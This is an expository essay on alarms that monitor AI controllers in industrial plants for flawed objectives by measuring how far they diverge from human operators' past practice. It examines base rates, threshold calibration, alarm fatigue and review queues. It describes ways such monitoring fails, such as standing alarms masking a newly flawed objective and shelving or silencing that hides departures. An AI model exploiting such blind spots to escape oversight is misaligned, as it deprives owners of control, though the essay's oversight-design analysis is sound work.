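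The pilots often disagreed. Li measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On whether a flight was abnormal, alpha was 0.38 for flights that both methods flagged, 0.27 for those that only the whole-approach method flagged, and 0.04 for those that only the moment-by-moment method flagged. Some of the disagreement may have come from the displays, since the pilots saw the same flight in different formats. Their ratings of abnormality and hazard had a correlation of 0.90, so the pilots hardly distinguished between the two. If plant engineers behave similarly, the verdict on an alarm could depend a good deal on who reviews it.

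Because Li picked the 16 flights for variety, the ratings don't show what share of all 88 mattered for safety. They also come from only four pilots. The safest conclusion is that some highly unusual flights are dangerous, some are harmless, and experienced pilots don't always agree on which are which.

In another test, on 25,519 flights, Li measured how many known problems such methods catch. Airlines already check flights against fixed limits, such as a maximum speed at 1,000 feet, and grade violations by severity. When each method flagged the most unusual 10% of flights, the moment-by-moment method caught about 70% of the flights with the most severe violations, and the whole-approach method caught 30%. A third method, developed at NASA, caught 12%, barely more than the 10% expected from random selection. A violation lasting a few seconds has little effect on a score for the whole approach.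 In one case, the nose rose so quickly at landing that the tail risked striking the runway, but the whole-approach and NASA methods did not use pitch rate.

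## False alarms and the choice of threshold

Li fixed the number of alarms in advance by flagging the most unusual 10% of flights. A plant's owner instead sets a threshold and gets however many alarms it produces. Whether the alarms are worth answering depends largely on how many are false.

### Counting true and false alarms

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes to its AI controllers, such as retraining one or rewriting its objective, and 20 of the changed controllers have a flawed objective. The alarm goes off for 90% of the flawed controllers and 5% of the sound ones.

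| | Flawed objective | Sound objective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |

Only 18 of the 67 controllers that set off an alarm are flawed, a precision of about 27%. The absence of an alarm is fairly reassuring, since only 2 of the other 933 controllers are flawed.

If b is the base rate, d the share of flawed controllers that the alarm catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

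precision = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

With d fixed at 90%, precision varies enormously:

| Base rate | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 64% | 15% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 95% | 65% | 27% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 67% | 17% |

No one seems to have measured the base rate for industrial controllers, so an owner can't be sure which row applies. Catching more flaws barely improves precision. In the original example, catching all 20 flawed controllers would raise it from 27% to 29%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 42%.

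Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. He imagined a small installation producing a million audit records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw so few real alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate.

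The base rate of flawed objectives in a plant is probably higher than that of computer intrusions, because an intrusion affects only a few records while a flawed objective persists across a controller's decisions. If 2% of controllers have a flawed objective, about 2% of all controller decisions come from a flawed controller.

The problem has persisted in computer security. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considered a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of its data packets, a typical figure for published methods. If an analyst can review 12 alerts an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. This assumes that analysts review each false positive separately. Grouping related alerts would presumably mean far fewer analysts were needed.

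Erbacher also found published papers using "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. For example, *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) uses it for the share of alarms that are false. By that definition, the alarm in the example has a rate of 73%, not 5%. Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, can also mislead. The alarm is right in 949 cases out of 1,000, but one that never went off would be right in 980.

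### Many checks a day

So far each controller has counted as one case. An alarm on a running plant may check 50 variables every five minutes, which makes 14,400 checks a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% per check then gives 144 false alarms a day. Reducing this to one a day would require a rate of about 0.007%.

The average of 144 alarms a day holds whether or not the variables move independently, but the pattern of alarms changes. If every check is independent, the daily total is usually between 120 and 168, and each five-minute round has about a 40% chance of producing at least one alarm. If all 50 variables always cross their limits together, the plant gets about three bursts of 50 alarms a day, and roughly one day in 18 has no alarms. If each burst also lasts an hour, bursts occur about once every four days and contain 600 alarms each.

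Real plants are somewhere in between, because load, pump speed and power tend to rise and fall together. An engineer who combines the 50 variables into one distance makes only 288 checks a day, which gives about three false alarms at the same 1% rate.

Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, works through the case of a proposed orbital data centre that would check 100,000 channels every second, or make 8.64 billion checks a day. Keeping purely random alerts to one every ten days would require a threshold of about 6.8 standard deviations. The plant with 14,400 checks a day needs a threshold of about 4.0 to keep false alarms to one a day.

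Turyshev warns that very high thresholds can hide slowly developing faults, and recommends gathering evidence in layers, with fixed limits for immediate dangers and other checks for persistent changes, odd combinations of readings and differences from the rest of the fleet. In a divergence alarm, the fleet comparison could miss a flawed objective because a company may install the same one at every site. Similarly, Tematelewo found that four methods of detecting blocked rain gauges did well when the blocked gauges were scattered at random but struggled with large clusters of them.

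### A threshold set on human logs

These calculations need the right false-alarm rate, and the obvious way to measure it for a divergence alarm gives the wrong one. In *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, Adnan (2013) estimates the rate for ordinary process alarms from historical readings taken while nothing was wrong. This is sensible for pump pressure, since a healthy pump will probably behave next month much as it did last month. Applying the same procedure to a divergence alarm would mean building the baseline from part of the human log, holding back the rest, and setting the threshold so that only 1% of the held-back records exceed it.

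That 1% is how often the *operators* would set off the alarm, P(D > γ | operators), where D is the measured distance and γ the threshold. The false-alarm rate is how often an AI with a sound objective would set it off, P(D > γ | AI with a sound objective). This rate is probably higher than 1% if the AI gets much better results than the operators did.

In the invented chilled-water plant, suppose the operators' water temperature varies around 7°C in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4°C. A threshold of 1.03°C above or below 7°C gives the desired false-alarm rate of 1% per check. The AI's temperature has the same spread around 9°C, which in this version is the right temperature for the owners. It exceeds the threshold at 99.2% of checks, or about 286 of the 288 each day. The actual false-alarm rate per check is therefore about 100 times the figure in the engineer's report.

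The result is a *standing alarm*, which stays active for a long time because the condition behind it persists. A random false alarm, by contrast, goes away, so the next one is a new event that someone can check. If a software upgrade later gives the AI a flawed objective, the standing alarm will already be on, so nothing will change on the operator's screen.

Some alarm software can repeat an alarm that stays on. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial software, describes a re-alarm time, after which an alarm that is still active becomes unacknowledged again, as if it had just occurred. With a re-alarm time of one hour, an AI that kept the water at 9°C continuously would cause about 24 announcements a day from this one variable. The repetition might get someone to investigate, but the alarms would still be false.

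Calibrating the threshold properly requires AI controllers whose objectives people already know to be sound. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate per controller is below 5%, an engineer would need to test 59 of them without an alarm, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 5%. Few owners have that many. Simulated controllers could make up the shortfall, though a more capable AI may later depart further from historical practice than any of them did.

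The engineer can underestimate even the operators' own rate by holding back random five-minute records. Almost identical records from five minutes earlier stay in the baseline, so the held-back records look more normal than next summer's will. Holding back whole months is safer. Axelsson reported a similar objection to some early tests of intrusion-detection systems, whose developers had trained them on data very like the evaluation data.

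### Higher limits, timers and deadbands

Process engineers have several standard ways to reduce false alarms, and most work well against noise. Applied to water temperature in the invented plant, they give these shares of time with the alarm active:

| Setting | Operators, around 7°C | Sound AI, around 9°C |
|---|---|---|
| Limit 1.03°C from 7°C | 1% | 99.2% |
| Limit 1.6°C from 7°C | 0.006% | 84% |
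| Three consecutive readings beyond 1.03°C | 0.0001% | 97.7% |
| Limit of 1.03°C with a 0.5°C deadband | 1.2% | 99.99% |

The chance that a reading lies beyond a limit γ, when its average has shifted by μ and its standard deviation is σ, is

Q((γ − μ)/σ) + Q((γ + μ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the chance that a bell-curve variable is more than x standard deviations above its mean. With no shift, raising the limit from 1.03°C to 1.6°C removes over 99% of the alarms. With a shift of 2°C, it removes only about 15%. To get the AI's alarms down to 1%, the engineer would have to set the limit at about 2.9°C, and then the alarm would also stay silent for a flawed AI that sent out water at 9°C when 7°C was right.

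Higher limits also delay the detection of real faults. In one of Adnan's examples, faulty readings averaged two standard deviations above normal. Raising the limit from three to five standard deviations lengthened the average delay from 2.2 readings to 14.

A *delay timer* raises an alarm only after several consecutive readings pass the limit. If each reading has a probability p of passing it and the readings are independent, the chance that n in a row do so is

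pⁿ

At p = 1%, requiring two consecutive readings beyond the limit cuts the 144 false alarms a day to 1.4, and requiring three cuts them to about one every 69 days. But Adnan's formulas assume that readings are independent, which is doubtful for a large volume of water measured every five minutes. If one reading beyond the limit makes the next 80% likely to be beyond it too, the three-reading timer still leaves about 92 false alarms a day. The timer hardly affects detection of the AI at 9°C, because each reading has a 99.2% chance of being beyond the limit, which gives three in a row a chance of about 98%.

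A delay timer can also miss a real flaw or detect it late. The valve movement that trips the whole plant takes only one decision, so a three-reading timer would never detect it. If a flaw puts each reading over the limit half the time, the timer would take an average of 14 readings, or 70 minutes, to raise an alarm. Adnan proposes a looser rule, which could require, for example, that any two of the last three readings be over the limit. By his formula, this would leave about 2.8 false alarms a day, twice as many as requiring two in a row, but it should detect intermittent problems sooner.

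*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also proposes waiting-time policies, in its case for responding to alarms about hackers. Hackers are so rare among users that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Waiting helps only if real and false alarms become easier to tell apart over time, and an AI with a sound objective can depart from historical practice for just as long as one with a flawed objective.

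With a *deadband*, the alarm goes on at one limit and clears only when the reading has moved some distance back towards normal. If p₁ is the chance that a reading passes the first limit and p₂ the chance that it is back inside the clearing limit, the alarm is active for a share of the time equal to

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

A deadband prevents chattering, in which a reading hovers near the limit and keeps switching the alarm on and off. If half the readings are over the limit, the alarm goes on 72 times a day without a deadband. A deadband that lowers p₂ from 50% to 10% reduces this to 24 times a day, but increases the share of time the alarm is active from 50% to 83%. For the AI at 9°C, the alarm is already almost continuous, and a deadband makes it continuous because the reading almost never returns to the clearing limit.

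Engineers can also set separate limits for each operating state. Suppose operators send out water at 7°C on hot days and 9°C on mild ones. If the hot-day limits applied every day, the alarm would go off on nearly every mild day, even with the operators in charge. A single range wide enough for both would miss an AI that sent out 9°C water on a hot day. Separate limits avoid both problems, but they make the alarm more likely to go off when the AI departs from past practice on a hot day, which is a drawback if the departure is an improvement.

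If an engineer has only 100 independent readings for a state, only about one will fall beyond its 1% limit, which is little data for estimating that limit. Operators may also resist limits that vary by state. In *A Study on the Relation between Alarm Deadbands and Optimal Alarm Limits*, Naghoosi, Izadi and Chen acknowledge that process variables behave differently in different modes of operation but think operators are unlikely to accept a deadband that keeps changing.

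An engineer could silence the standing alarm by making "AI in charge" a separate state, with limits centred on 9°C. As with a rolling baseline, the original departure would then count as normal even if nobody had explained it. This change needs the same approval as a new baseline.

### Setting the threshold from costs

An alarm with a precision of 27% may still be well worth answering if a missed flaw costs far more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the objective is flawed, C_F the cost of acting on a sound controller, and C_M the net loss that acting on a flawed one would prevent. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C_F and that of doing nothing is pC_M, so the owner should act when

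p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Suppose a false alarm costs €2,000 in engineers' time and lost savings, and a miss costs €50,000, the figure used for a cooling interruption in the earlier chiller calculation. The owner should then act whenever the probability of a flaw exceeds 3.8%. In the example with 67 alarms, acting on all of them wastes €98,000 and prevents €900,000 of losses. But if half the sound controllers set off the alarm, there are 490 false alarms and precision is 3.5%. Acting on every alarm then wastes €980,000 to prevent the same €900,000 of losses, so the owner would do better to ignore them.

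The owner can also use the costs to choose the threshold itself, by minimising the expected cost per controller:

C_F(1 − b) × false-alarm rate + C_M b × miss rate

Adnan minimises a similar weighted sum, subject to a limit on the average detection delay. With a base rate of 2%, the weights here are €1,960 on the false-alarm rate and €1,000 on the miss rate. Raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point therefore costs about twice as much as raising the miss rate by one point, although a single miss costs 25 times as much as a single false alarm.

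To see how the best threshold moves, suppose each controller's distance score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and flawed controllers average 3. Sound controllers average 0 if they behave like the operators, but might average 2 if they have found better methods. In both cases, the best threshold is the score at which the likelihood ratio equals 1.96, the ratio of the two weights.

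| | Sound controllers average 0 | Sound controllers average 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest threshold | 1.72 | 3.17 |
| False-alarm rate | 4.2% | 12% |
| Flaws missed | 10% | 57% |
| Cost per 1,000 changes | €184,000 | €805,000 |

With no alarm, the 20 flawed controllers would cost €1 million. A well-placed threshold therefore still saves money when sound controllers average 2, though much less than before. But an engineer who had calibrated on human logs would probably leave the threshold at 1.72. About 61% of the sound controllers would then set off the alarm, and the total cost would be about €1.3 million, more than with no alarm.

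### Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft

Some designers have had to keep false alarms very rare even though a miss could kill someone. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now. If that path comes within a safety margin of the mapped terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

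The high-level requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say this order, with collision prevention last, was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and so lose all its protection.

The designers used a test of pilots' judgement to decide what counted as a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They also rated the timing and their own anxiety. The results led to a limit of 1.5 seconds. An intervention would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots could also choose a mode with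 smaller safety margins for low flying, or switch the system off.

Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors. Failing to detect a person in the doorway could injure them, while a false detection is a small inconvenience because people can usually take the stairs. Lift door designers can therefore accept many more false alarms.

The cost of a false alarm should include the expected loss from staff disabling the alarm. In the case where sound controllers average 0, the divergence alarm saves about €816,000 per 1,000 changes. If each false alarm had a 1% chance of making staff disable it for the next 1,000 changes, the expected loss would add about €8,000 to the direct cost of €2,000. The owner should then act only when the probability of a flaw exceeds about 17%, instead of 3.8%.

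The aircraft system was easier to calibrate than a divergence alarm for two reasons. Its designers tested the limit on pilots, the people it would protect, whereas a divergence alarm takes its limit from operators and applies it to an AI. The designers could also let the system wait until almost the last moment to act, because it can calculate how close the aircraft is to the ground. No instrument measures the equivalent distance for a missing term in an objective.

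## Alarm fatigue in control rooms

*Alarm fatigue* is the loss of attention and response in people who receive too many alarms, or too many useless ones. The F-16 pilot who expected colleagues to switch off a safety system after one false fly-up was predicting a sudden form of it. Refineries and power stations have struggled with a slower form for decades. A divergence alarm would probably go to people who already have many alarms to answer.

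### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and lightning started a fire. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated. According to its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a valve on the outlet of one vessel was shut although the control system showed it open. Flammable liquid kept flowing in until the vessel was full, then escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe failed at the knock-out drum, which catches liquid before it reaches the flare. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked out and exploded, some five hours after the trouble started.

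Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, reports that more than one alarm sounded every two to three seconds for several hours after the lightning strike. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Several operators failed to notice the liquid building up in the knock-out drum. Most of the 2,040 alarms appeared as high priority, though many were only informational, and nothing distinguished the safety-critical ones.

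Alarm overload was one of several causes of the explosion. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep running a unit that should have been shut down. Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion, so besides fewer and clearer alarms, HSE recommended plants whose ultimate safety did not depend on an operator responding to one.

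HSE then paid contractors to survey alarm systems. *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) describes the work, which included visits to 15 plants and a survey of 96 control room operators. According to Human Factors 101's summary of the final report, the problems at Milford Haven were widespread and preventable.

Foord's *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction* reprints an invented incident, based on real ones, from the opening of another report. Alarms arrive at over 30 a minute for 20 minutes while an operator tries to save his plant. He silences them without looking at the list. When he opens it, he finds eight pages of standing alarms and misses a high tank level because it is in the middle of page five. Gas escapes soon afterwards. An alarm that nobody needs to act on can therefore still do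 harm by taking up a line on the screen.

### Targets and standards

The survey led to a guide that much of the industry still uses. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published it in 1999 as Publication 191, and the current edition, the fourth, is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009, and the international standard, IEC 62682, incorporated much of ISA-18.2. British plants have good reason to follow IEC 62682, because HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* tells inspectors to treat the British edition as relevant good practice.

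*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, collects the main targets from these documents. The targets apply to one operator's console.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
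| Alarms active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (EEMUA: under 10) | More than 20 |

An *alarm flood* begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two limits works like a deadband, so a rate hovering around ten doesn't count as several floods.

An operator's allowance of one alarm every ten minutes comes to 144 a day, which equals the number of false alarms in the earlier example with 50 variables. A divergence alarm built that way would use the whole allowance on false alarms, leaving none for real faults such as a pump failure.

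The average target assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading return to normal. The target for upsets has a more explicit basis. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an earlier study that used video of operators handling upsets in a realistic simulator. From how often the operators did each task and how long it took, the researchers estimated that an alarm took about 49 seconds to handle. Other research suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the time available. Dividing 49 by 0.8 gives 61 seconds per alarm, so an operator can handle about ten in ten minutes.

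The estimate comes from training sessions, where operators presumably expect something to go wrong. A tired operator at four in the morning may well be slower.

### How many alarms operators get

Reising and Montgomery compared real control rooms with the targets. Working with the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a group of companies that studies how plants handle upsets, they collected one to three months of data from each of 37 consoles, mostly in North America. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, with a median of 1.77. About a third met the target of less than one, and about a quarter had between one and two, which EEMUA called manageable.

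Alarm rates were much worse during upsets. On 24 of the 37 consoles, at least one ten-minute period had more than 100 alarms. Only two consoles came close to the limit of ten, and they may not have had a serious upset during the study.

The averages include upsets as well as steady running, so they overstate the alarm rate in normal operation. But companies had data more readily available for their better consoles, so the averages probably understate the rate across the industry. An earlier HSE survey had found about five alarms per ten minutes. Reising and Montgomery concluded that the steady-state target was achievable, but that meeting the target for upsets would require alarm systems that adapt to the state of the plant.

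At 49 seconds each, 2.3 alarms in ten minutes take up about 19% of an operator's time, while a hundred would need more than eight operators working without a break. The average alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to the workload at the worst moments. A divergence alarm could add to that workload, because an AI may act in ways the log never recorded when the plant is in trouble. Its distance from the baseline could then cross the threshold while many other alarms are going off.

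Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing from the professional body for the energy industry, gives higher figures from the software vendor Matrikon:

| | EEMUA target | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Peak alarms per ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
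| Average standing alarms | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |

These figures are rough at best. The daily and ten-minute averages don't match, since 2,000 alarms a day is about 14 every ten minutes, not eight. A vendor of alarm software also tends to see plants that need it, so its sample may not be typical. Both sets of figures are old, and modern plants may do better or worse.

No single cause seems to explain why alarm rates differ between consoles. Reising and Montgomery tested 14 possible influences on the average alarm rate, including the number of control valves, the number of standing alarms and how often staff reviewed the most frequent alarms. Few were strongly related to the alarm rate on their own. A model combining several explained a little over half the variation, but with only 40 sets of data, such a model can easily fit chance patterns.

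The cause can be much clearer within a single plant. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant with about one alarm a minute, where nine alarms accounted for 85% of the activity. One of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which reduced the average rate by 26% and cut standing alarms from 30 to eight. The plant still had about seven alarms every ten minutes, far above the target.

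### Useless alarms

People also stop responding to alarms for reasons other than overload. Explosions at the Esso gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two people in September 1998, and investigators found that operators there routinely ignored alarms. The operators received 300 to 400 a day, and 8,500 in one incident. The Energy Institute comments that they had little choice. That seems right for 8,500 alarms, but 300 to 400 a day is only two or three every ten minutes, about the average in the ASM study. An operator could in principle look at all of those, so it seems more likely that the operators had learned that most of the alarms were not worth looking at.

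The distinction matters for a divergence alarm, which might go off only once a week and still teach people to ignore it.

Laboratory experiments support this explanation. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, had students do a demanding main task while true and false alarms went off. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so if a quarter were true, they answered about a quarter. Most of the rest answered nearly all alarms or nearly none.

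Matching is a poor strategy if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. In the earlier example of 67 alarms with a precision of 27%, an engineer who investigated 27% of them at random would check 18 and find about five of the 20 flawed controllers. That is about 24% of the flawed controllers, although the alarm flagged 90% of them.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Thirty-two students tracked a target while monitoring a system with the help of an automated aid. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to misses. It made them less ready to act when the alarm went off (compliance) and less willing to trust its silence and get on with the main task (reliance). Misses seemed to affect only reliance. An owner who accepts many false divergence alarms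 in order to catch every flaw may therefore find that staff respond less readily to alarms and also keep checking the AI when the alarm is silent.

Evidence from real work is less clear. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for a "cry wolf" effect among American air traffic controllers, whose software warns them when two aircraft may come too close. Of the 495 warnings analysed, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings, but the study found no sign that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the warning appeared.

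The controllers probably did better than Bliss's students because they had much more information. A controller watches the aircraft on a screen, and can often see that a warning is false or that a conflict is coming. Also, more than half of the controllers' warnings were true, and ignoring a true one could kill hundreds of people. False warnings could still have done harm that the study didn't detect, because it compared centres as they were, and differences in traffic or staffing could have hidden an effect.

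An operator facing a divergence alarm is in some ways more like the students than the air traffic controller. The screen may show that the AI is running one chiller instead of two, but not whether its objective accounts for equipment wear or whether the owners still care about having a backup. An engineer who can read the objective and look up why the plant has two chillers is more like the air traffic controller, so they have a better chance of ignoring only the false alarms.

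### How well operators agree

Someone has to judge afterwards which alarms were false before anyone can measure the false-alarm rate or improve the threshold. The operators who received the alarms are the obvious people to ask.

In *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, Atkinson (2015) tested how far operators agree about the usefulness of alarms. The study used the Alarm Usefulness Questionnaire, which comes from the HSE survey and later appeared in EEMUA's guide. Operators sort each alarm into one of five categories: required action, required a check, noted, of little use, or nuisance. Qualified operators with at least three years' experience worked through a 90-minute exercise in a simulator that copied their control room. A scripted series of faults gave everyone the same alarms in the same order, typically two to four every ten minutes.

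| | Acid plant exercise | CO plant exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 13 | 6 |
| Alarms rated | 28 | 23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.175 | 0.196 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

Li used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement among the airline pilots. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. The operators scored far below both. Five thought one alarm in the acid exercise required action, three thought it required a check, four merely noted it and one called it a nuisance.

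These figures call for some caution. Alpha can be low even when people often give the same answer, if most answers fall into one category, and many of the ratings in the acid exercise were "action". The categories may also be at fault, as Atkinson doubted that action, check and noted form a scale of usefulness, since an operator can find all three valuable. The operators also came from a single plant. But the pilots who reviewed unusual flights agreed only slightly better, with an alpha of 0.38 at most, so experts' disagreement about unusual events is unlikely to be limited to this questionnaire.

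The questionnaire had been in use for well over a decade before this test. Atkinson writes that its creators called its scoring weights "fairly arbitrary", and that later guides left out this warning but kept the score. EEMUA's 2024 edition still has an appendix on the questionnaire.

Operators' feedback is therefore a weak label for a divergence alarm. Suppose reviewers judge each of the 67 alarms correctly 70% of the time. They will mark about 13 of the 18 real flaws as real, along with about 15 of the 49 false alarms. The owner will believe that precision is 41% when it is 27%. About five flawed controllers will be recorded as false alarms, and an engineer who later adjusts the threshold to avoid similar alarms will make the system worse at catching real flaws.

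Asking several people helps only if their mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for a crew that trained together. The question is also wrong for this purpose, because an operator may honestly call a divergence alarm a nuisance if there was nothing to do about it at the time, even though it had correctly detected a flawed objective. Evidence from the plant, such as a repaired sensor or a term later added to the objective, would make a better label but takes much longer to collect.

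### Whether a divergence signal is an alarm

Process engineers use the word "alarm" more narrowly than most people do. The IChemE Safety Centre, drawing on the standards, describes an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out before the problem gets worse. Human Factors 101 concludes that a signal with no definable response should not be an alarm.

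An operator can respond to a "tank nearly full" alarm by closing the inlet, but the right response to an alarm that the AI differs from past practice depends on the cause. It could be to fix a sensor, rewrite the objective, update the baseline or leave everything alone. Finding the cause requires reading the objective, checking instruments and asking people why the plant ran as it did, which can take hours or days. An operator who spends 49 seconds on an ordinary alarm can't do this between other alarms.

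The best reply is that an owner can define a response. When a divergence alarm sounds, the operator switches back to the old controls, and engineers look for the cause later. Switching takes a minute or two and requires no diagnosis, so the alarm would formally meet the definition. This makes sense if the old controls are safe, the crew has stayed in practice with them and false alarms are rare. If most alarms are false, the crew will often give up the AI's savings for nothing. Changing controllers during an upset could also create a new problem, and an operator who has learned that the AI is usually right may hesitate to switch.

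Telling the operator to check whether the alarm is real before acting is a poor compromise. During the first Channel Tunnel fire, in 1996, the operator's instructions began with checking for a false alarm. According to Foord, this contributed to a significant delay before anyone told the train driver about the fire, and the official report recommended removing the step. A check that takes hours would be far worse if the departure from historical practice were dangerous.

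Many ordinary alarms also lack a defined response. Bransby and Jenkinson found that plants very rarely had written responses to all their alarms, and the exception was a nuclear power station. This is probably a reason to fix the existing alarms rather than add another without a response.

Owners might also want to claim a divergence alarm as a safety measure. HSE allows a plant to count an alarm towards reducing the risk of a major accident, provided the function includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries it out. Such alarms need more documentation, training and testing than others. HSE's lower class covers alarms that reduce risk by a factor of up to ten, which means they fail at least one time in ten. Atkinson notes that safety studies often claim, with no real justification, that the human response fails one time in ten.

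If the divergence alarm catches 90% of flawed objectives and operators respond correctly to 95% of alarms, together they deal with 85.5% of the flaws and reduce the risk by a factor of about seven. If operators respond to only 27% of alarms, the factor falls to 1.3. Both figures assume that operators respond in time to prevent harm, which is far from certain if finding the cause takes days.

### Remedies that transfer

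The process industries have a fairly standard set of remedies for overload, some of which suit a divergence alarm better than others.

*Rationalisation* means reviewing each alarm to decide whether it should exist, and recording why. A team of operators and engineers asks what the operator should do, how much time there is and what happens if nobody responds. Applied to the invented chilled-water plant, this would probably replace a general alarm about the AI's behaviour with a more useful one. If the worry is losing cooling when the only running chiller trips, the operator needs an alarm for "one chiller running and the other unable to start", and the response is to call a mechanic. Whether the objective ought to value a running backup is a separate question that can wait for an engineer during normal working hours.

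Rationalisation works well for hazards that someone can name. But a divergence alarm is supposed to catch omissions that nobody has thought of, and no review can turn an unknown omission into a specific alarm with a specific response. Rationalisation would therefore remove the easy cases from the control room and leave it unclear where to handle the hard ones.

Alarm priorities transfer only in part to divergence alarms. The usual aim is for about 80% of alarms to be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Foord mentions a Mediterranean gas platform with 6,000 alarms, half of them top priority, whose operators said they could not tell from the priorities which alarm to answer first. EEMUA's prioritisation methods use the severity of the consequence and the time before it happens, but a divergence measure gives neither. Swapping the lead pump can produce a much larger distance than a dangerous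 valve movement, so ranking alarms by distance may put the harmless ones at the top. A better rule would rank them by what the AI did. Any action that touches a relief valve or removes a backup could go to the top of the list, however small the distance.

*Shelving* lets an operator hide a nuisance alarm for a limited time, after which it comes back automatically. It suits a faulty sensor that someone will repair tomorrow. A divergence alarm caused by a lasting improvement would keep coming back, and someone would have to shelve it each time. Shelving the whole alarm would also hide any new departure, including one caused by a flawed objective. Shelving only one explained departure, such as chilled water at 9°C on mild days, would be safer because the alarm would keep checking everything else. The shelving record should include a reason, a name and an expiry date.

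Staff will find their own way to silence an alarm if the official procedure is too awkward. At a liquefied natural gas plant, operators had to reset each alarm by hand, and it would not sound again until they did. Foord reports that when an alarm was irritating, operators deliberately didn't reset it, and they did this without going through any suppression procedure. The alarm then stayed silent indefinitely, with no record of who had decided this or why.

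Repairing the few worst alarms also applies here, if repeated alarms for the same departure count as one. The sound AI that held water at 9°C triggered 286 alarms a day, all for one departure with one explanation. Grouping them into a single item would remove nearly all the load without hiding anything, as long as the item reopens if the departure grows or spreads to other conditions.

### An engineer's review queue

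Most divergence signals seem better suited to a review queue than to the control room. Each item would describe a departure, the conditions in which it occurs and the terms of the objective that might explain it. An engineer would investigate within a set time and record the cause.

The process industries already have non-alarm categories for signals of this kind. EEMUA's guide has separate sections on alerts, events and prompts, which it groups as similar functions that are not alarms. Foord gives a stricter example from nuclear submarines, which have only about 30 alarms, all for conditions that could kill someone or sink the vessel. The crew calls the thousands of other deviations warnings.

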